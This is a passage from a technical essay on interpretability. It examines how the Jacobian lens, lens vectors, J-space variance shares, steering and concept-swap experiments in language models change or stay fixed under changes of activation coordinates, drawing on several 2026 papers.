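where $C$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows when every token in the vocabulary has equal weight. Relabelling the final hidden state with $A$ multiplies each unembedding vector by $A^{-\top}$, and the change in $C$ cancels this, so the inner product stays the same.

The formula assumes that independent concepts are also statistically independent across the vocabulary, and it depends on a chosen relative scale for the concepts. Weighting all tokens equally is another choice, which makes a rare word fragment count as much as "the". A different tokenizer would give a different $C$.

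For the final hidden state, the corresponding metric is $C$ itself. The Fisher metric $H$ is also a covariance of the unembedding rows, but it weights each token by its predicted probability. The causal inner product therefore gives the same geometry for every prompt, which suits questions about how concepts relate in general. The Fisher metric measures how much a displacement changes one prediction. If only two tokens are likely, $H$ gives almost no length to directions that change only the other tokens' logits, while $C$ still gives them length.

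*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), a more recent paper on steering, uses the average unembedding vector $\bar w$ as alternative coordinates for the final state. A small displacement $\delta$ changes $\bar w$ by $H\delta$, so moving $\bar w$ in a chosen direction $\beta$ requires $\delta = H^{-1}\beta$ if $H$ is invertible. FishBack would use the same direction at the final layer. At earlier layers the two directions may differ, because $G$ also depends on how the intervening layers transform a displacement.

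## Coordinate dependence in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens uses a language model's activations partway through its computation to find the words the model is disposed to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) introduced the lens and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens gave "nine" at some middle layers and "seven" at later ones. A linear change of coordinates on the activations doesn't change the words the lens finds, but it does change several other measurements made with the lens, because they treat a gradient as if it were a displacement.

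### From a middle layer to words

At each token position, a transformer has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be this vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to it affects the final layer at the same position and at all later positions $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues compute the Jacobian for these effects and average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text:

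$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation $h$ by $J_\ell$, applies the model's final normalization and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the lens lists the tokens with the highest scores. An older method, the logit lens, does the same with $J_\ell = I$. The two agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens is unreliable in earlier layers.

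Each token has a *lens vector* $v$, the corresponding row of $W_UJ_\ell$. Apart from the normalization, the token's score is $v^\top h$.

Gurnee and colleagues also define *J-space*, the set of all linear combinations of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative coefficients. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, which they approximate with the gradient pursuit algorithm.

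### Relabelling the middle layer

The effect of a change of coordinates follows from these definitions and the rules in the first section. Suppose we replace $h$ by $Ah$ at the middle layer and compensate in the later computation. Every Jacobian in the average is then multiplied by $A^{-1}$ on the right, and so is the average. The readout becomes

$$(J_\ell A^{-1})(Ah) = J_\ell h,$$

so the scores are the same as before. A lens vector is an averaged gradient and therefore becomes $A^{-\top}v$, while the activation becomes $Ah$. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, give the same derivation and conclude that only the products of lens vectors with displacements are intrinsic to the model.

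Suppose a layer has two activations, currently $(2, 1)$, and the lens vectors are $(1, 1)$ for "dog", $(1, 0)$ for "pet" and $(1, -1)$ for "car". The table shows what happens if we multiply one of the activations by ten and compensate so that the network's output stays the same.

| Quantity | Original | First activation × 10 | Second activation × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | $(2, 1)$ | $(20, 1)$ | $(2, 10)$ |
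| Lens vector for "dog" | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.1, 1)$ | $(1, 0.1)$ |
| Scores of "dog", "pet" and "car" | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Cosine similarity of the "dog" and "car" vectors | 0 | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best approximation of the activation by one lens vector | "dog" | "pet" | "dog" |
| Share of the activation's squared length it explains | 90% | 99.8% | 9% |
| Effect of adding the "dog" vector on "dog" and "car" | +2 and 0 | +1.01 and −0.99 | +1.01 and +0.99 |

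The last row concerns steering, which adds a lens vector to an activation. This uses a gradient as a displacement, which amounts to steepest ascent under the Euclidean metric. Steering towards "dog" leaves the score of "car" unchanged, lowers it or raises it, depending on the coordinates. Only rotations and reflections preserve every entry from the cosine similarity down. Uniform rescaling preserves the similarities and shares, but changes the strength of an added lens vector.

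The scores depend on where we put the zero point, because the lens multiplies $J_\ell$ by the activation itself, much as gradient times input multiplies a gradient by the image. If we measure the second coordinate of the activation from 2 instead of 0, the activation becomes $(2, -1)$ and the scores become 1, 2 and 3, which reverses the ranking. A linear change of coordinates avoids this problem because it leaves the zero point fixed.

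Later studies use some measures that stay the same under a linear change of coordinates and others that do not. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets a direction in two ways. It ranks words by the inner product of their lens vectors with the direction, and it approximates the direction with a few lens vectors. If the direction is a difference between activations, the ranking is the same in all linear coordinates. The approximation can select different words in different coordinates, as in the example.

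*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses the lens to pass information from one model to another. The sender selects 32 words and transmits their scores, and the receiver constructs a vector from its own lens vectors for those words. This works between models of different widths and, as the paper points out, doesn't require their activation coordinates to match. But the sender first scales every lens vector to unit length, so changing its activation coordinates can change which words it selects. In the example, it would rank "dog" first in the original coordinates and "pet" first after the first activation is multiplied by ten. The receiver's reconstruction favours a vector of small Euclidean length, which also depends on the coordinates.

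### The J-space share of variance

In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 lens vectors improved the approximation of a typical activation more than random directions did. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variance of the activations beyond what an equally large random set explained. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that most of the information in the activations lies outside the J-space.

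The 10% figure depends on Euclidean length in the network's native coordinates, because that length determines the nearest point, the variance and the distribution of the random directions. In the example above, the share explained by a single lens vector ranges from 9% to 99.8% depending on the coordinates, for the same activation and scores. A small share of variance therefore doesn't mean the J-space has a small share of the influence on the output.

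They also identify the middle layers as a distinct stage of the computation. Three of their measurements don't depend on the choice of linear coordinates because they use only the readout: how often the lens predicts the next token, how sharply the scores peak on a few words, and how long a word stays at the top from one position to the next. Two other measurements depend on Euclidean geometry. One compares the angles among lens vectors at different layers. The other shows that the next feedforward block amplifies lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random vectors of the same length.

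### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether lens vectors affect the model's output, Gurnee and colleagues prompted it to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens vector of the chosen item for that of another item in the category. After a swap from soccer to rugby, the model named rugby.

Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the lens vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$ of the two items. The swap first computes the coefficients $c = V^\dagger h$, where $h$ is the activation and $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. It then exchanges the two entries of $c$ and updates $h$ to match, leaving the part of $h$ perpendicular to both lens vectors unchanged.

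The coefficients depend on the coordinates even though the scores do not. In the example above, $(2, 1)$ is the sum of one "dog" vector and one "pet" vector, so swapping their coefficients has no effect. If we multiply the first activation by ten, the coefficients become 1 and 199, and the swap moves the activation vector from $(20, 1)$ to $(20, 199)$, which is $(2, 199)$ in the original coordinates.

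In a further experiment, they repeated the swaps with parts of a *concept vector*. To get this vector, they recorded the model's activation when it was asked to talk about a concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component made of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. With all changes scaled to the same magnitude, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials with lens vectors, 59% with J-space components and 5% with remainders.

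The three success rates don't depend on the coordinates, because each trial added a particular displacement to the activations, and the model would give the same answer if both were converted to other coordinates. But the displacements were chosen using Euclidean geometry in the native coordinates. The same method in other coordinates would give a different component and remainder for each concept, and changes of equal magnitude in the native coordinates would generally have unequal magnitudes in others. Magnitude may not explain the whole difference in success rates. In a related experiment, where the model had to report a concept injected into its activations, the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength.

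The low success rate of the remainder also follows partly from its definition. At the nearest point in the J-space, the remainder has an inner product of zero with every lens vector used in the approximation. If the vector for the concept's own word is among those 16, adding the remainder has no first-order effect on that word's average score. This holds in all linear coordinates, since a product of zero stays zero. The experiment also shows that the later, nonlinear layers rarely reconstruct the concept from the remainder.

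Gurnee and colleagues tested this by holding the relevant lens coefficients at their values from an unmodified run, at every position and layer. The remainder's success rate in the swap experiment then fell to zero. Holding the coefficients fixed is equivalent to holding the corresponding scores fixed, and this condition is the same in all linear coordinates. However, the scores can be restored in many ways, and a correction along the lens vectors, as in the swap, again depends on Euclidean geometry.

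### Averaging over contexts

The lens combines Jacobians from many contexts. Let $J_c$ be the Jacobian in context $c$. If the same matrix $A$ relabels the activations in every context, it makes no difference whether we convert before or after averaging:

$$\mathbb E_c[J_cA^{-1}] = \mathbb E_c[J_c]\,A^{-1}.$$

A nonlinear relabelling has a different Jacobian $A_c$ at each activation, so the average becomes $\mathbb E_c[J_cA_c^{-1}]$. In general, no single matrix converts the old average into the new one.

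Suppose a layer has one activation $h$, which is 1 in one context and 3 in another, and the later layers give one word the score $h^2$ and another the score $3.5h$. The derivatives of the first score are 2 and 6, which average 4, and the derivative of the second is always 3.5, so the lens ranks the first word higher at every positive activation. In the coordinate $u = h^2$, the first score is $u$, with a derivative of 1. The second is $3.5\sqrt u$, with derivatives of 1.75 and 0.58, which average 1.17. The lens now ranks the second word higher, although the model's scores in each context are unchanged.

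There is some reason to consider only linear relabellings of the residual stream. Layers add vectors to it, and a nonlinear relabelling would turn this addition into a more complicated operation.

The average also depends on the choice of prompts. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare it with the best linear prediction of the final activations $y$ from the middle ones, which has the slope

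$$W^\star = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The two are equal if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution. Under a linear relabelling, $W^\star$ also becomes $W^\star A^{-1}$. The best linear prediction includes a constant term that would compensate for a shift of the zero point, but the lens omits it.

For other distributions, the average Jacobian and the slope generally differ. Yan and colleagues estimated two errors at each layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, one from the model's nonlinearity and one from the non-Gaussian distribution of its activations. Both errors shrank towards the output, which could explain why the lens is unreliable in early layers. However, their formula for the total error adds two quantities with different units, a squared error in the output and a squared error in the slope. Multiplying the middle activations by ten would divide the slope term by 100 and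 leave the output term unchanged.

They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared Jacobian norm. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest norms made the lens better at finding the right intermediate concepts. This selection could also change if we used different coordinates for the activations.

### Which directions survive the average

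Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian assumption because transformers have a few activations that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They instead ask which directions keep a large effect after averaging. Let $K(c,\tau)$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a middle-layer position to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later. For an input direction $v$ of unit length, they write the averaged response as a product of three factors:

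$$\|Jv\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v).$$

The *magnitude* $a(v)$ is the average length of the individual responses $K(c,\tau)v$. The *lag coherence* $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the fraction of this length that remains after averaging the responses over later positions within each context. The *context coherence* $\rho_c(v)$ is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. If a direction raises a score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its magnitude is 3 but its context coherence is 0, so it disappears from the average, while a direction that always raises the score by 1 remains.

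The lens therefore favours directions whose effects are large and similar at successive positions and in different contexts. For a given displacement, relabelling the middle layer doesn't change the responses at the final layer, so both coherences stay the same. But it changes which displacements have unit length, and therefore the magnitudes of the effects and the ranking of directions. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that non-Euclidean norms would also be reasonable.

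Averaging matrices is also different from averaging their singular vectors. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ each have a clear leading direction, but their average has entries $(2, 2)$ and no leading direction. Ostrow and colleagues construct larger examples in which every matrix has the same steeply falling singular values, but the average has almost equal ones.

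They then computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open language models, using text that ranged from recipes to computer code. In two-dimensional plots of the singular values and of the spaces spanned by the leading singular vectors, the average Jacobian lay apart from the individual ones. A leading direction of the average therefore need not be a leading direction in any particular context.

Lens vectors are mixtures of the average's singular vectors. If $w$ is the unembedding vector of a word, its lens vector is

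$$J^\top w = \sum_i\sigma_i\,(u_i^\top w)\,v_i,$$

so each input direction $v_i$ counts in proportion to its singular value and to how well the corresponding output direction $u_i$ matches the word.

None of the three factors measures how much the activations vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction that averaging favours can explain almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it. Their proof uses two directions, of which only the first survives averaging. The activations have variance $\beta$ along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the first explains the fraction $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the variance. By choosing $\beta$, we can give this fraction any value between 0 and 1 without changing any Jacobian.

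Ostrow and colleagues change the data to vary the fraction of variance that the surviving direction explains, but changing the coordinates also varies it. With $\beta = 0.01$, the fraction is 1%. If we multiply the first activation by ten and compensate so that the network's output is unchanged, the activation's variance becomes 1 and the fraction rises to 50%. Ostrow and colleagues consider their result consistent with the finding of at most 10% in Claude, but it would be equally consistent with a finding of 90%.

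The experiments used two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences with three hidden states. In one test, the states moved around a ring of eight positions at different speeds, and faster states had lower lag coherence. The leading directions of the lens matched the states in the predicted order in every run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. The theory has not yet had a comparable test in a large language model, where the hidden states are unknown.

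### Lens vectors in other models

Murphy and Brostow estimated lens vectors for 45 open models, including language models and image classifiers, and used them to test steering independently. In 18 of 19 language models, adding a word's lens vector at a middle layer made it the top-ranked word for 92% to 100% of the words tested. The exception, Qwen3-8B, reached only 52% at that depth but 98.7% at a later layer. The products of lens vectors also predicted how steering towards one word changed the probabilities of others, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The steps followed Euclidean gradients in the native coordinates, so the results show that these coordinates work well in practice but don't rule out others.

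Murphy and Brostow also give a reason to prefer them. Since a transformer's normalization layers can absorb only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, they conclude that a model's function fixes the angles between its lens vectors. Strictly, the function fixes these angles only in combination with the architecture.

The angles between lens vectors are also quite similar across independently trained models, which this argument doesn't imply because it concerns one model at a time. Murphy and Brostow compared these angles in language models from different families, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the unembedding vectors alone.

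They then used a set of words to find the rotation that best maps one model's lens vectors to another's, and steered the second model with rotated vectors for words outside that set. In late layers, the rotated vectors' side effects on other words had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the second model's own lens vectors. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, and a rotation combined with a rescaling based on each model's covariance reached 0.77, so most of the difference comes from how the two models scale their axes.

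Murphy and Brostow also tried a comparison that doesn't depend on linear coordinates. They replaced the ordinary inner product of two lens vectors with $v_s^\top C\,v_t$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the covariance, across texts, of the two words' scores before the final normalization. Like the nonlinearity coefficient, this measure is unchanged by a linear relabelling but depends on a dataset, here the passages used to estimate $C$. With this measure, the similarity between models in late layers was 0.91. It fell to 0.58 when Murphy and Brostow kept the same activations but replaced the averaged Jacobian with the identity, so the agreement does not come from the activations and unembedding vectors alone.
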